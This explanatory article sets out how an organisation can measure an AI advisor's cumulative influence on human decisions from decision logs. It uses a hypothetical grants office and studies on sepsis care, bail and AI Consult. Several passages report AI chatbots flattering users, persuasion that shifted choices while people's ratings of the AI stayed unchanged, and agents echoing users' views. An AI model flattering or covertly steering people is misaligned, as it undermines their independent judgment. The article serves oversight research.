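# Detecting an AI advisor's cumulative influence from an organization's decision logs

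## Why single decisions do not show an advisor's influence

An AI advisor is an AI system that recommends, drafts or comments while a person keeps the final decision. Medicine has many of them. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) mentions tools that help radiologists read images, help clinicians plan stroke care and screen patients for clinical trials. In one field experiment, a judge used an algorithm's advice on whether to release defendants before trial. Organizations that decide many cases usually keep a decision log, a time-stamped record of each decision, who made it and what information they used. An advisor that moves each decision only slightly can change the total a great deal over a year. The log is the natural place to look for that change, but reading it one entry at a time will not reveal it.

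A hypothetical grants office has 120 caseworkers in 12 local offices. Each caseworker decides 500 applications a year, so the office decides 60,000 a year, or 5,000 a month. Without an advisor, the caseworkers approve 40% of applications. Management then installs an AI advisor that reads every application and suggests approval or refusal. Suppose the advisor causes the approval rate to fall to 35%. The office then approves 21,000 applications a year instead of 24,000, so 3,000 fewer applicants get a grant.

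The advisor's influence is nearly invisible in any one caseworker's decisions. A caseworker approves 175 applications in the year instead of 200, about one fewer every two weeks. An auditor who checks one of the extra refusals finds support for it in the file, such as a thin budget or a vague work plan. Many applications are borderline enough that two careful caseworkers would disagree about them, and an advisor with a lean (a steady tendency to favour one defensible option over another) has to change the outcome of only some of those.

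Experts ordinarily disagree that much. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians written descriptions of difficult sepsis patients, with 14 to 16 possible treatments for each. Physicians working without AI advice chose, on average, 7.7 different treatments for the same patient. When choices vary this widely, hardly any single choice looks unusual.

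### Influence as a comparison with a decision nobody made

To claim that the advisor influenced a refusal is to claim that the same caseworker, with the same file on the same day, would have approved the application without the advice. Influence is the difference between the decisions people made with the advisor and those they would have made without it. Statisticians express this with potential outcomes. For application *i*, score an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, write Yᵢ(1) for the decision with the advisor and Yᵢ(0) for the decision without it, and then:

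influence on application *i* = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

A value of −1 means that the advice turned an approval into a refusal, and 0 means that it changed nothing. But each application is decided only once, either with the advice or without it. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, treat this as a missing data problem, in which at least one of the two decisions being compared is always missing. The statistician Paul Holland named it the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986. More detailed logging does not help, because the other decision was never made.

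The advisor's average effect over many applications can be estimated, though. In the grants office it is 0.35 − 0.40 = −0.05, which over 60,000 applications amounts to the 3,000 missing approvals. This figure is a net effect. The advisor may have only turned 3,000 approvals into refusals, or it may have turned 4,000 approvals into refusals and 1,000 refusals into approvals. As Wang and colleagues point out, even a randomized experiment cannot separate these possibilities, because nobody can observe the decisions with and without the advisor on the same case. The office can therefore know that it approved 3,000 fewer applications without being able to identify any applicant who lost a grant because of the advisor.

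The notation also leaves out how people change over time. A caseworker who has used the advisor for a year may have picked up its habits, and may decide differently even on a file that arrives without advice. Cumulative influence includes both the advisor's influence summed over many decisions and the changes in how people decide after long exposure. Wang and Baiocchi therefore let each decision depend on the person's whole history with the tool, and define four separate effects to describe it.

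### Random assignment, and how far to trust the result

An analyst with a log and no experiment might compare the applications on which caseworkers opened the advisor with those on which they did not. Suppose the advisor has no influence. Of the 60,000 applications, 20,000 are hard and caseworkers approve 20% of them. The other 40,000 are easy and caseworkers approve 50%, which gives the usual 40% overall. Caseworkers open the advisor on three quarters of the hard applications and one quarter of the easy ones. The approval rate is then 32% with the advisor and about 46% without it, a gap of 14 points that arises only because caseworkers open the advisor more often on hard applications.

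Difficulty is a confounder here because it affects both exposure to the advisor and the decisions, which distorts comparisons between decisions made with and without the advisor. Wang and colleagues give the example of a job-training program. Motivated people are more likely to enrol and more likely to find work whether they enrol or not, so trainees would do better than others even if the training were useless. If the log records difficulty, the analyst can compare hard applications with hard ones and easy with easy, but the analyst can't make this adjustment for a confounder that nobody recorded.

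Random assignment deals with both kinds. A computer, rather than a caseworker, randomly selects which applications come with advice. The two groups then have nearly equal shares of hard and easy applications, and they are similar in every other way, recorded or not. The applications without advice form the control group, and their approval rate stands in for the missing Y(0). The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) arranges its topics by the rule that determines who gets the treatment, which shows how important the assignment method is.

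Chance still leaves the groups slightly unequal. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if someone repeated the draw many times. Say the grants office splits one month's 5,000 applications evenly and finds approval rates of 40% without the advisor and 35% with it. The standard error of that 5-point gap is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 2,500 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 2,500) ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the estimate, here from 2.3 to 7.7 points. An analyst who builds intervals this way will capture the true value in about 95 experiments out of 100. This one excludes zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation of the gap. It is still wide: over a year's applications it allows anything from about 1,400 to 4,600 lost approvals. With a whole year of evenly split applications the interval narrows to between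 4.2 and 5.8 points, or roughly 2,500 to 3,500 approvals.

The same formula shows why watching individuals does not work either. One caseworker's 500 applications, split evenly for a full year, give a standard error of 4.3 points, and a measured fall of 5 points would then be compatible with anything between a small rise in approvals and a fall of 13 points. (If the office assigns whole caseworkers to work with or without the advisor, rather than single applications, the standard error for the office as a whole grows, because one person's decisions resemble each other.)

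### Why acceptance rates, override counts and self-reports mislead

An experiment takes planning, and most organizations already have simpler measures. The most common is the acceptance rate, the share of cases in which the person's decision matches the advice. This rate includes every case in which the person would have made the same decision without the advice.

In the sepsis experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues hid the AI's advice on one randomly chosen case per physician. Physicians picked the recommended treatment 8.0% of the time without seeing the advice and 26.8% of the time when they saw it, so the advice accounts for only 18.8 points of the 26.8% acceptance rate. In easier cases, nearly all acceptances can be choices that clinicians would have made anyway. When the same researchers ran their system over past hospital records, its recommendations matched what clinicians had done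 without seeing them in 67.6% of decisions about fluids and 90.5% of decisions about vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. A 90% acceptance rate for vasopressors would therefore be compatible with the advice having no influence.

If caseworkers in the grants office agree with the advisor on 54,000 of the 60,000 applications, the acceptance rate is 90%. The advisor may simply be good at predicting what they would have decided without it, in which case approvals stay at 24,000. Or they might have agreed with it on 51,000 applications unaided, and it turned another 3,000 approvals into refusals, reducing approvals to 21,000. Management would see the same 90% acceptance rate in both cases.

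*Beyond AI advice* (2026) corrects for this by counting acceptance only where the person first disagreed with the AI. Where a dataset has no first answer from the same person, the method uses a control group that received no advice. It divides the shift among advised people by the share of the control group that disagreed with the AI on the same case. In the sepsis totals, 92% of unaided choices differed from the recommendation and advice shifted choices toward it by 18.8 percentage points, so the advice removed about a fifth of the disagreement. This is a much better measure, but it cannot be calculated from an ordinary log, because it requires either a decision made before the advice appeared or a group that never saw the advice. The method also sets the rate to zero where people moved away from the recommendation, which makes sense for measuring acceptance but leaves out real changes in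 decisions when the goal is to measure influence.

Override counts measure how often people reject the advice, but people who reject it may still be influenced by it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers 1,243 firings of an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 742 of them, or 59.6%. The software asked for a reason, and in 661 of the overrides the clinician planned to do something that the alert could well have prompted: repeat the blood pressure measurement (283), review the chart (188), talk to the patient (179), or order a different dose (11). Some would have done these things anyway. An override can also mean that the message was a duplicate or came at a bad moment, which is why *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* advises managers not to rely on a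 single override rate.

People also take part of the advice and change the rest. In the sepsis experiment, physicians who saw a poor recommendation chose a neighbouring treatment, one step away from it, 38.8% of the time, for instance by keeping the AI's fluid plan and altering the vasopressors. Unaided physicians chose these treatments 25.5% of the time on the same kind of case. That difference alone could be chance. But when the recommendation was good, physicians chose neighbouring treatments less often than unaided colleagues, and the contrast between good and poor recommendations was far too large to be chance. A log that records only whether advice was followed would count all of these choices as rejections, and Sivaraman and colleagues argue that future studies should give up that division.

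Advice can affect whether people decide at all, as well as what they decide. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered hard questions about details in films and could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, while people who could consult an AI declined 6% of the time. When the advice appeared unasked and no money was at stake, the share fell from 35% to 1%. In the grants office, a caseworker who would have written to an applicant for a missing document might similarly refuse the application straight away. An override count would show only that the refusal matched the recommendation, not that the caseworker would otherwise have asked for the document. It would also miss the influence of an advisor that only drafts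 case summaries, because a summary that opens with an applicant's weak accounts contains no recommendation to override.

The remaining option is to ask people how much the advisor influenced them, but their accounts can overstate or understate it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision after talking with an AI chatbot, after talking with another person, or with no advice. They rated the AI advisors as more convincing and more trustworthy than the human ones, yet donations did not differ between the groups. Using the ratings to measure influence would have suggested an effect that did not appear in the donations.

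The opposite error seems more worrying for an organization that wants to detect a lean. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, and then rank them again. When the AI fitted its arguments to the participant's circumstances and values, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, against 35.0% otherwise, and they moved towards the AI's ranking. Their ratings of the AI's correctness, trustworthiness and five other qualities did not detectably change. They did report feeling more influenced, so self-reports have some value, but they cannot show how many approvals an advisor changed. Written justifications are even weaker evidence. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin found that after a trial in which an AI agent argued for randomly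 assigned options, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments in their justifications and only 15% mentioned the agent. The free-text reasons in a decision log are much the same kind of justification.

### A shift may be an improvement

An advisor's influence can be good or bad, and the fall in the approval rate from 40% to 35% would look the same either way. The 3,000 missing approvals might be ineligible applications that tired caseworkers used to approve, or they might be sound projects that lost their funding.

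In the film experiments, the shift did harm because the researchers chose questions that the AI got wrong. In one of them, with no money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10% when AI advice was available, while people's confidence more than doubled. In the sepsis experiment, physicians who saw a single recommended treatment moved markedly towards it. The recommendations were often poor, and following them every time would have produced an optimal choice in only 31.8% of decisions. These physicians chose optimally in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for unaided physicians. That difference could be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that the advice helped, but it gives no sign that being influenced made these physicians' decisions worse.

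To tell the two apart, an organization needs a standard of quality independent of the advisor. Sivaraman and colleagues had five experienced specialists rate every possible treatment for each patient without seeing any AI output. The grants office could similarly have senior caseworkers who have not used the advisor assess a random sample of files with the advice removed. Even these caseworkers may disagree about applications on which reasonable people differ. Whether the office should approve 35% or 40% of applications is then a policy question, and no one at the office has decided it if the shift was not measured.

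## Choosing which effect to estimate

Before measuring the advisor's influence, an analyst has to choose which effect to estimate. The result depends on how long caseworkers have used the advisor and whether they still have it. The advisor can also change many decisions that the approval rate alone doesn't reveal.

### Four effects from four approval rates

The four effects that Wang and Baiocchi define differ in who has used the tool before and who is using it now. In the grants office, write Yₜ(past, present) for the share of applications that the caseworkers would approve in month *t*. "Past" is 1 if they had the advisor in every earlier month and 0 if they never had it. "Present" is 1 if they have it in month *t* and 0 if they do not. Then:

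global effect = Yₜ(1, 1) − Yₜ(0, 0)

immediate effect = Yₜ(0, 1) − Yₜ(0, 0)

habituation effect = Yₜ(1, 1) − Yₜ(0, 1)

skilling effect = Yₜ(1, 0) − Yₜ(0, 0)

The global effect is the difference between always having had the advisor and never having had it. The immediate effect is the difference it makes the first time a person uses it. The habituation effect is the further change in advised decisions that comes from repeated use, and the skilling effect is the change that earlier use leaves in a person's unadvised decisions. Suppose that the approval rates in month 12 (invented, like everything about this office) are these:

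| | No advice in month 12 | Advice in month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the advisor before | 40% | 38% |
| Had it in months 1 to 11 | 39% | 35% |

The immediate effect is 38 − 40 = −2 points, the habituation effect is 35 − 38 = −3 points, and the global effect is 35 − 40 = −5 points. The global effect always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, because Yₜ(0, 1) cancels when you add them. The skilling effect, 39 − 40 = −1 point, is not part of that sum. It matters when the office removes the advisor. If management switched it off for experienced caseworkers in month 12, approvals would rise from 35% to 39%, and an analyst who took those 4 points for the advisor's whole influence would miss a fifth of it. (Hiding the advice on single applications picked at random runs into a similar bias.)

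Cumulative influence over a year depends on the global effect in every month. The loss of 3,000 approvals a year is based on a steady effect of −5 points. If the effect instead starts at −2 points in month 1 and grows evenly to −5 points in month 12, it averages −3.5 points and the first year's loss is 2,100. Extrapolating from a pilot that ended after month 1, when the effect was −2 points, would give a loss of only 1,200 a year.

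The length of a period also matters. Wang and Baiocchi treat each decision as one period, but a caseworker in the grants office decides about 42 applications a month. With monthly periods, any habit that forms within the first few weeks counts towards the immediate effect.

### What the signs mean

Wang and Baiocchi define their effects on outcomes, such as what happens to a patient, so a positive effect is a benefit and a negative one is a harm. If the immediate effect is negative and the habituation effect is positive, people probably need time to learn the tool, which they could do in realistic training before using it on real cases. If the immediate effect is positive and the habituation effect is negative, an early benefit is wearing off. People may have begun to accept advice without checking it, or to ignore it. The signs are the same in either case, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend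 interviews to find out which is happening.

An organization that wants to measure influence should define the effects in terms of decisions rather than their quality. The sign of each effect then shows only which way decisions shifted, not whether they improved. In the grants office, the immediate and habituation effects are both negative, so caseworkers refuse more applications when they first see the advice and more still once they are used to it. The skilling effect of −1 point means that former users remain slightly stricter. Wang and Baiocchi would call a negative skilling effect "deskilling", but that word fits only when the measure is quality.

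Habituation can make people more or less likely to follow an algorithm's advice. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models three ways a judge's readiness to follow an algorithm could change with exposure. A judge who sees advice on most cases may follow it more, because people like to decide by a consistent procedure. A judge who can act on only a limited number of high-risk warnings may follow fewer of them as they accumulate. A judge who sees the algorithm make mistakes may trust it less. Raji and Liu draw these behavioural assumptions from earlier research, and an organization cannot know in advance which will hold for its own staff.

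A growing global effect does not prove habituation, however. Nobody has any earlier exposure in month 1, so the habituation effect is then zero, and the identity gives

change in global effect since month 1 = change in immediate effect since month 1 + habituation effect in month *t*.

In the grants office, the global effect went from −2 to −5 points. The immediate effect was −2 points in both month 1 and month 12, so habituation accounts for the whole change. Suppose instead that the immediate effect on caseworkers who first saw the advisor in month 12 were −4 points. Habituation would then account for only 1 point of the change. Retraining the experienced caseworkers would not remove the other 2 points, which would come from something that also affects first-time users, such as weaker applications, a tighter budget or a new version of the advisor. Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm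 stays fixed during a trial, but they acknowledge that large language models, which write free text and adapt to their users, do not fit that assumption.

Few trials measure any of these effects. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm assistance from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Every trial included people who used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 (18.6%) examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or lingered after its removal. That count may be slightly off, because an AI tool made the first pass through the papers and the researcher who checked its work corrected 36 entries on this question. The median number of decisions per person was 28, about three weeks' work for a caseworker in the grants office. There is therefore little evidence about how a year of advice affects people. To estimate all four effects in one trial, Wang and Baiocchi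 propose a stepped double wedge design, which starts and stops the algorithm for different people at random dates.

### Changes that cancel out

All four effects are net effects, so opposite changes can cancel out. Suppose the advisor changes 6% of the grants office's decisions from approval to refusal and another 6% from refusal to approval. The office still approves 40% of applications, so the effect on the approval rate is zero. But 12% of decisions have changed, and over a year 3,600 applicants lose a grant and 3,600 others gain one.

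To detect this, the office needs the advisor's recommendation on every application, including those that caseworkers decided without seeing it. It can get these from silent recommendations, which the system records but does not show to the decision-maker. As in the sepsis experiment, the analyst then compares how often caseworkers agree with the recommendations they see and with those they don't. In this example, they agree with 70% of hidden recommendations and 82% of visible ones. If a computer chose at random which recommendations to hide, the advice accounts for the 12-point difference. With one month's 5,000 applications split evenly, the standard error of this difference would be only 1.2 points, so the office could detect it quickly.

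The rise in agreement is the minimum share of decisions that the advisor changed. Wang and Baiocchi call a decision "yielding" if it agrees with the recommendation only when the person sees it, and "contrarian" if it agrees only when the person does not see it. Agreement rises by the share of yielding decisions minus the share of contrarian ones. If 14% of decisions were yielding and 2% contrarian, agreement would rise by 12 points, but the advisor would have changed 16% of decisions. Analysts often assume contrarian decisions do not occur, which seems risky in an office where some people resent the advisor.

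In a Wisconsin court, an algorithm's recommendations changed bail decisions in opposite directions, and the changes nearly cancelled out. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, where a judge either demanded cash bail or released the person without a deposit. The judge saw the algorithm's recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of cases. The judge demanded cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the recommendation and 25.6% with it, but agreement with the algorithm rose from 69.9% to 75.5%, an increase of 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0. Seeing the recommendation made the judge demand cash bail more often where the algorithm recommended it (52%, up from 43%) and less often where it recommended release (11%, down from 15%).

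In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the research on AI in criminal courts and concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. That may well be right, but where a study compared only average rates, larger changes in opposite directions could have partly cancelled out, leaving a modest effect.

Effects can also cancel out when people choose an amount instead of saying yes or no. Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, asked clinicians to set radiation doses for past cancer patients, first alone and then with an AI recommendation. Most of the statistical tests showed no significant average shift in dose. Yet the clinicians changed 57% of their 72 lung cancer decisions and 47% of their 72 liver cancer decisions, mostly towards the AI's recommendation.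 This evidence is weaker than the court evidence because no control group reconsidered its doses without AI, so the clinicians might have made some of the changes anyway. Each test also covered so few decisions that it could easily have missed a real shift.

### The spread of decisions

The clinicians also agreed with each other more, on average, once they had seen the AI's recommendation. An advisor can have this effect even if it doesn't change the average decision, so an organization should treat the spread of decisions as a separate outcome. If strict caseworkers in the grants office become more lenient and lenient ones stricter, the office may still approve 40% of applications while individual caseworkers' approval rates move closer together. Applicants might welcome that, since the result would depend less on who read the file. But caseworkers who used to make different mistakes may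 now all make the same ones as the advisor.

One way to measure spread is the standard deviation of caseworkers' approval rates. Suppose it is 6 points among caseworkers without the advisor and 3 points among those with it, and that both groups receive similar applications. Some of this variation is chance. Even if every caseworker applied the same standard, a year of 500 applications each would produce a standard deviation of √(0.40 × 0.60 / 500) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points. Removing the chance part leaves

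√(6² − 2.2²) ≈ 5.6 points without the advisor and √(3² − 2.2²) ≈ 2.0 points with it.

The advisor has therefore removed nearly two thirds of the real differences between caseworkers, although the raw figures suggest only half.

It is hard to predict whether advice will make people's decisions more or less alike. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with about 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, including investing, giving money away and estimating a tax bill. Each participant faced ten of these. For each one, they said which way they were inclined, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to decide alone or to talk to a chatbot first. The chatbot was sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter people and support their views, and 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's first inclination. Of 249 experts surveyed,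 82.3% expected such a chatbot to push people further in the direction they already favoured.

Talking to the chatbot moved people away from their initial inclinations. People inclined towards a high choice, such as giving more money, chose 0.113 standard deviations lower after the conversation than similar people who decided alone. Those inclined towards a low choice chose 0.103 higher. The gap between the two groups shrank by 0.216 standard deviations, but the average over everyone would have barely changed if the groups were about equal in size. When the researchers told the chatbot to be even more supportive, the narrowing nearly vanished. Conlon and Schwardmann think the most likely explanation is that the ordinary chatbot also raised points that people had neglected. The effect did not detectably change over the ten tasks, but the median participant finished the experiment in an hour,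 so this is little evidence about habituation over a year.

### Access and use

Conlon and Schwardmann chose when people talked to the chatbot. In most organizations people choose for themselves, so the effect of access differs from the effect of use. The effect of access is the change from making the advisor available, whether or not anyone opens it, while the effect of use is the change in the cases where someone consults it.

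Suppose that caseworkers in the grants office have to open the advisor themselves and do so on 25,000 of the 60,000 applications, as in the earlier example of easy and hard files. A random comparison of caseworkers with and without access finds 3,000 fewer approvals, which is an access effect of −5 points over all applications. If the advisor has no influence on the applications where nobody opens it, all 3,000 belong to the 25,000 where somebody did, and the effect of use is

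−3,000 / 25,000 = −12 points.

The skilling effect breaks that assumption. If caseworkers with access also have a 1-point lower approval rate on the other 35,000 applications, that accounts for 350 of the missing approvals, and the effect of use shrinks to −2,650 / 25,000, or about −10.6 points. Both figures avoid the confounding in a direct comparison of opened and unopened applications.

Managers deciding whether to keep the advisor need the effect of access, because access is what they control. The effect of use is more helpful to someone trying to improve the advice, but it applies only to the cases on which people choose to consult the advisor, and they do not choose at random. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment wanted to consult the chatbot more often on complex tasks and on those with a correct answer, and less often on moral ones. If caseworkers began to open the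 advisor on other kinds of application, the effect of use could change.

### Influence and quality

Quality needs a separate estimate. Conlon and Schwardmann could estimate it because some of their tasks had correct answers. On those tasks, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller.

Organizations seldom have a record of which decisions would have been correct. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process that the system is supposed to improve. The grants office learns whether a project succeeds only if it approves the application, so it never finds out how many refused projects would have succeeded and cannot calculate its error rate. This is called the selective labels problem.

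Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomized comparison can still estimate the change in the error rate. In the earlier example, the advisor left approvals at 40% but changed 12% of decisions. Suppose that without the advisor, 30% of all applications are approved and succeed and 10% are approved and fail, and that with it the figures are 31% and 9%. Wrong approvals have fallen by 1 point. Random assignment gives the groups with and without the advisor the same share of good projects, so approving 1 point more of them means refusing 1 point fewer. Wrong refusals have therefore also fallen by 1 point, and the total error rate by 2 points, although its starting level is unknown. The method assumes that the advice affects a project only through the decision. It would fail if, for example, caseworkers passed the advisor's suggestions on to applicants and so improved their projects.

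The office can then combine the two results, because every changed decision either corrects a mistake or makes a new one. If 12% of decisions changed and errors fell by 2 points, the advisor corrected mistakes on 7% of applications and caused new ones on 5%. In Dane County, the recommendations influenced the judge's decisions, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate. They counted it as an error to release someone who went on to miss court or commit a crime, or to impose cash bail on someone who would have done neither.

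An organization can rarely afford to estimate every effect, so it should start from the question it most needs to answer.

| Question | Effect to estimate | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| How far has the advisor moved decisions by now? | Global | People who have always had it and people who never have |
| What does it do when people first get it? | Immediate | First-time users and people who have never had it |
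| Does its influence grow or fade with use? | Habituation | Long-time and first-time users, both with advice |
| Would removing it undo its influence? | Skilling | Former users and people who have never had it, both without advice |
| Does it change decisions in both directions? | Effect on agreement | Agreement with shown and with silent recommendations |
| Does it make people decide more alike? | Effect on spread | Variation between people with and without it |
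| Should the organization keep offering it? | Access | Everyone offered it and everyone not offered it |
| What does the advice do when someone reads it? | Use | The access effect, divided by the share of cases where people open it |
| Are decisions better? | Effect on quality | Error rates, or the change in them, with and without it |

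## What the decision log must record

An ordinary decision log records the case, the caseworker, the decision and the date, which isn't enough to estimate most of these effects. The log must also record what the advisor recommended, whether the caseworker saw it, and why some applications came with advice and others did not. Nobody can reliably reconstruct these details afterwards, so the grants office should start recording them before it starts using the advisor.

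### One record, field by field

Here is one invented record from the grants office, with the analysis that fails if a field is missing.

| Field | Example entry | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case features fixed before advice | Application 12,407; €18,000 requested; first-time applicant; two years of accounts | Comparing similar applications, and checking that random assignment produced similar groups |
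| Decision-maker | Caseworker 73, office 7 | Separating habituation from the immediate effect, and calculating correct standard errors |
| Assignment | Show advice; random draw with a 50% chance | Estimating the effect of access |
| Display and opening | Displayed 10:41, opened 10:42 | Estimating the effect of use |
| Text of the advice | "Refuse: no quotes for the equipment" | Finding changes that cancel out |
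| Model and prompt version | Model 3.1, prompt 14 | Separating habituation from the effect of an update |
| Final decision | Refuse | Every estimate |
| Time of decision | 9 March, 10:58 | Following the effect from month to month, and checking that the advice came first |
| Later outcome | Unobservable, because the project got no grant | Estimating the effect on quality |

If the advisor could have given a different response, the logged alternative and its probability belong in the record too.

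The log needs separate fields for whether an application was assigned to receive advice and whether the advice was displayed, because software sometimes fails. Suppose the advisor times out on long applications, which caseworkers seldom approve. An analyst who compares applications by whether advice appeared would then have more long ones in the group without advice, and would mistake that group's low approval rate for an effect of the advisor. Comparing by assignment avoids this error. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes delays in AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes for errors at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Once many clinicians were using it at the same time, its responses slowed so much that Penda had to rewrite part of the code.

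The decision-maker field should identify each caseworker by a permanent code, so that the analyst can tell from earlier records how long that person has used the advisor. It must also allow for two people sharing a case. At Penda, 1,166 visits involved both clinicians who had the tool and clinicians who did not, mostly because of shift changes, and the researchers had to exclude those visits.

Versions change more often than managers may realise. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that model providers release new versions, organizations adjust their prompts, and the document collections a system searches change over time. The version field should cover all three. A new funding guideline in the advisor's document collection could change its recommendations even if the model stays the same.

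### Silent recommendations

The test for changes that cancel out relies on silent recommendations. In the grants office, the procedure for recording them could be:

1. When an application is complete, the system saves a copy of it.
2. The advisor reads that copy, and the system stores its recommendation with the time and version.
3. A computer decides at random whether to show the recommendation. The advisor receives no information about this draw.
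4. If the draw is to hide it, the system withholds everything the advisor produced, including summaries, colour codes and any reordering of the queue.
5. The caseworker decides, and the system adds the decision to the same record.

The advisor should run on hidden cases at the same time as on the others, because recommendations generated at the end of the year would probably come from a newer version of the model.

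Penda used silent recommendations on a large scale with AI Consult, a tool that marks each part of a clinician's notes green, yellow or red. A red result opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the rest it ran in "shadow mode", which logged the results without displaying them. Penda tracked the share of visits in which the last check on any part of the notes was red. In the first month, this share was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the warnings than among those who did not. Penda responded with coaching and by sending clinicians their own figures, and the share then fell substantially in the group with the tool. Without the silent results, Penda might have credited the tool with fixing problems that clinicians would have fixed anyway.

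AI Consult also shows that when a tool runs several times on one case, its earlier warnings can change the notes that later checks read. It runs a new check whenever the clinician leaves a field such as the history or the diagnosis. A warning about a thin history may lead the clinician to write more, and the next check then reads the expanded notes. Only the first check in a visit is unaffected by earlier warnings in that visit, and even that check reflects what the clinician has learned from previous visits. In the group with the tool, the share of visits with an initial red result fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid the errors, a lasting change that would count as a skilling effect. But Penda was also adjusting the prompts during the first month, partly to reduce unnecessary alerts. The silent results help separate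 the two explanations, because a more lenient prompt would produce fewer red results in both groups.

Silent recommendations work much less well for an agent that converses, because it has no single output to store and a hidden run can't reproduce the questions a caseworker would have asked. The agent's answers depend heavily on those questions. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomized trin which clinicians used an AI for diagnosis, either as a first opinion or as a second opinion after entering their own. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the second-opinion cases, compared with 3% of the first-opinion cases.

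An agent that hears the user's opinion before advising can look influential when it isn't. Suppose a caseworker tells the agent that an application looks weak, the agent agrees, and the caseworker refuses it as planned. If the agent had assessed the same application without talking to the caseworker, and its advice had been hidden, it might have recommended approval. Agreement would then be higher with visible advice than with hidden advice, although the agent had only repeated the caseworker's opinion. An office with such an agent should store the whole conversation but estimate influence by comparing the decisions of people or cases with and without access to the agent. Wang and Baiocchi's framework covers only tools that give a single recommendation per case.

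### Judgments recorded before the advice

The office can also ask caseworkers what they would decide before they see the advice. Research on advice-taking calls this the judge-advisor procedure: a person (the judge) makes an initial decision, receives advice, and then makes a final decision. If the decisions are amounts, the usual measure is

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

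Suppose the grants office also sets the size of each grant. A caseworker first writes down €18,000, sees the advisor suggest €12,000 and settles on €15,000. The weight of advice is (15,000 − 18,000) / (12,000 − 18,000) = 0.5, so the caseworker moved halfway to the advisor's figure. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and a weight of 1 means the caseworker adopted it. If the caseworker had reacted against the advice and awarded €19,200, the weight would be −0.2.

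The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the initial amount and erratic when the two are close. If the advisor suggests €17,900 and the caseworker moves from €18,000 to €17,500, the ratio is 5. Analysts often drop cases with small gaps and set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, but this hides people who react against the advice. The log should therefore keep the initial, suggested and final amounts.

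An average weight is also a poor measure of how much money has moved. Suppose one caseworker starts at €18,000, receives advice of €12,000 and gives it a weight of 0.2, which lowers the grant by €1,200. Another starts at €10,000, receives advice of €10,500 and gives it a weight of 0.8, which raises the grant by €400. The average weight is 0.5 and the average gap between advice and initial amount is −€2,750. The product of these averages implies an average cut of €1,375, but the actual average cut is €400. To measure cumulative influence on spending, the analyst should add up the changes in euros.

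For yes-or-no decisions, the equivalent measure is how often people switch after first disagreeing with the advisor. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) leaves out advice that matches the initial decision, because none of ten students in a pre-study changed their minds after seeing it. That saves time in an experiment, but participants learned that any advice they received would contradict them, which an office should avoid teaching its caseworkers.

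An office that records initial judgments still needs a comparison group without the advisor, because experienced caseworkers' initial judgments already include the skilling effect. In the earlier example, comparing those judgments with the final decisions would give an influence of −4 points instead of −5. People may also revise a decision just because someone asks them to look again, so the office should sometimes ask for a second decision without giving advice.

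Asking people for an initial judgment can itself change how they use the advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomized experiment with trainee teachers, in which those who had to form their own plan first were less susceptible to misleading advice from an AI. The paper suggests that they could compare the advice with their own plan. It also warns that commitment to a first answer might make people reject good advice. The experiment did not measure either mechanism.

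Other evidence fits this result but is weaker. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants gave their own opinion first, and those who spent longer on it were less likely to let the AI change their minds. The study did not assign the time at random, so people who took longer may have differed in other ways. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyses 206 answers from 27 people who had first disagreed with an AI. Higher confidence on a five-point scale went with lower odds of adopting the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58). If that ratio applies to one extra point of confidence, a 50% chance of switching would fall to about 37%. The analysis was exploratory and the sample small, but recording confidence takes a caseworker only a second.

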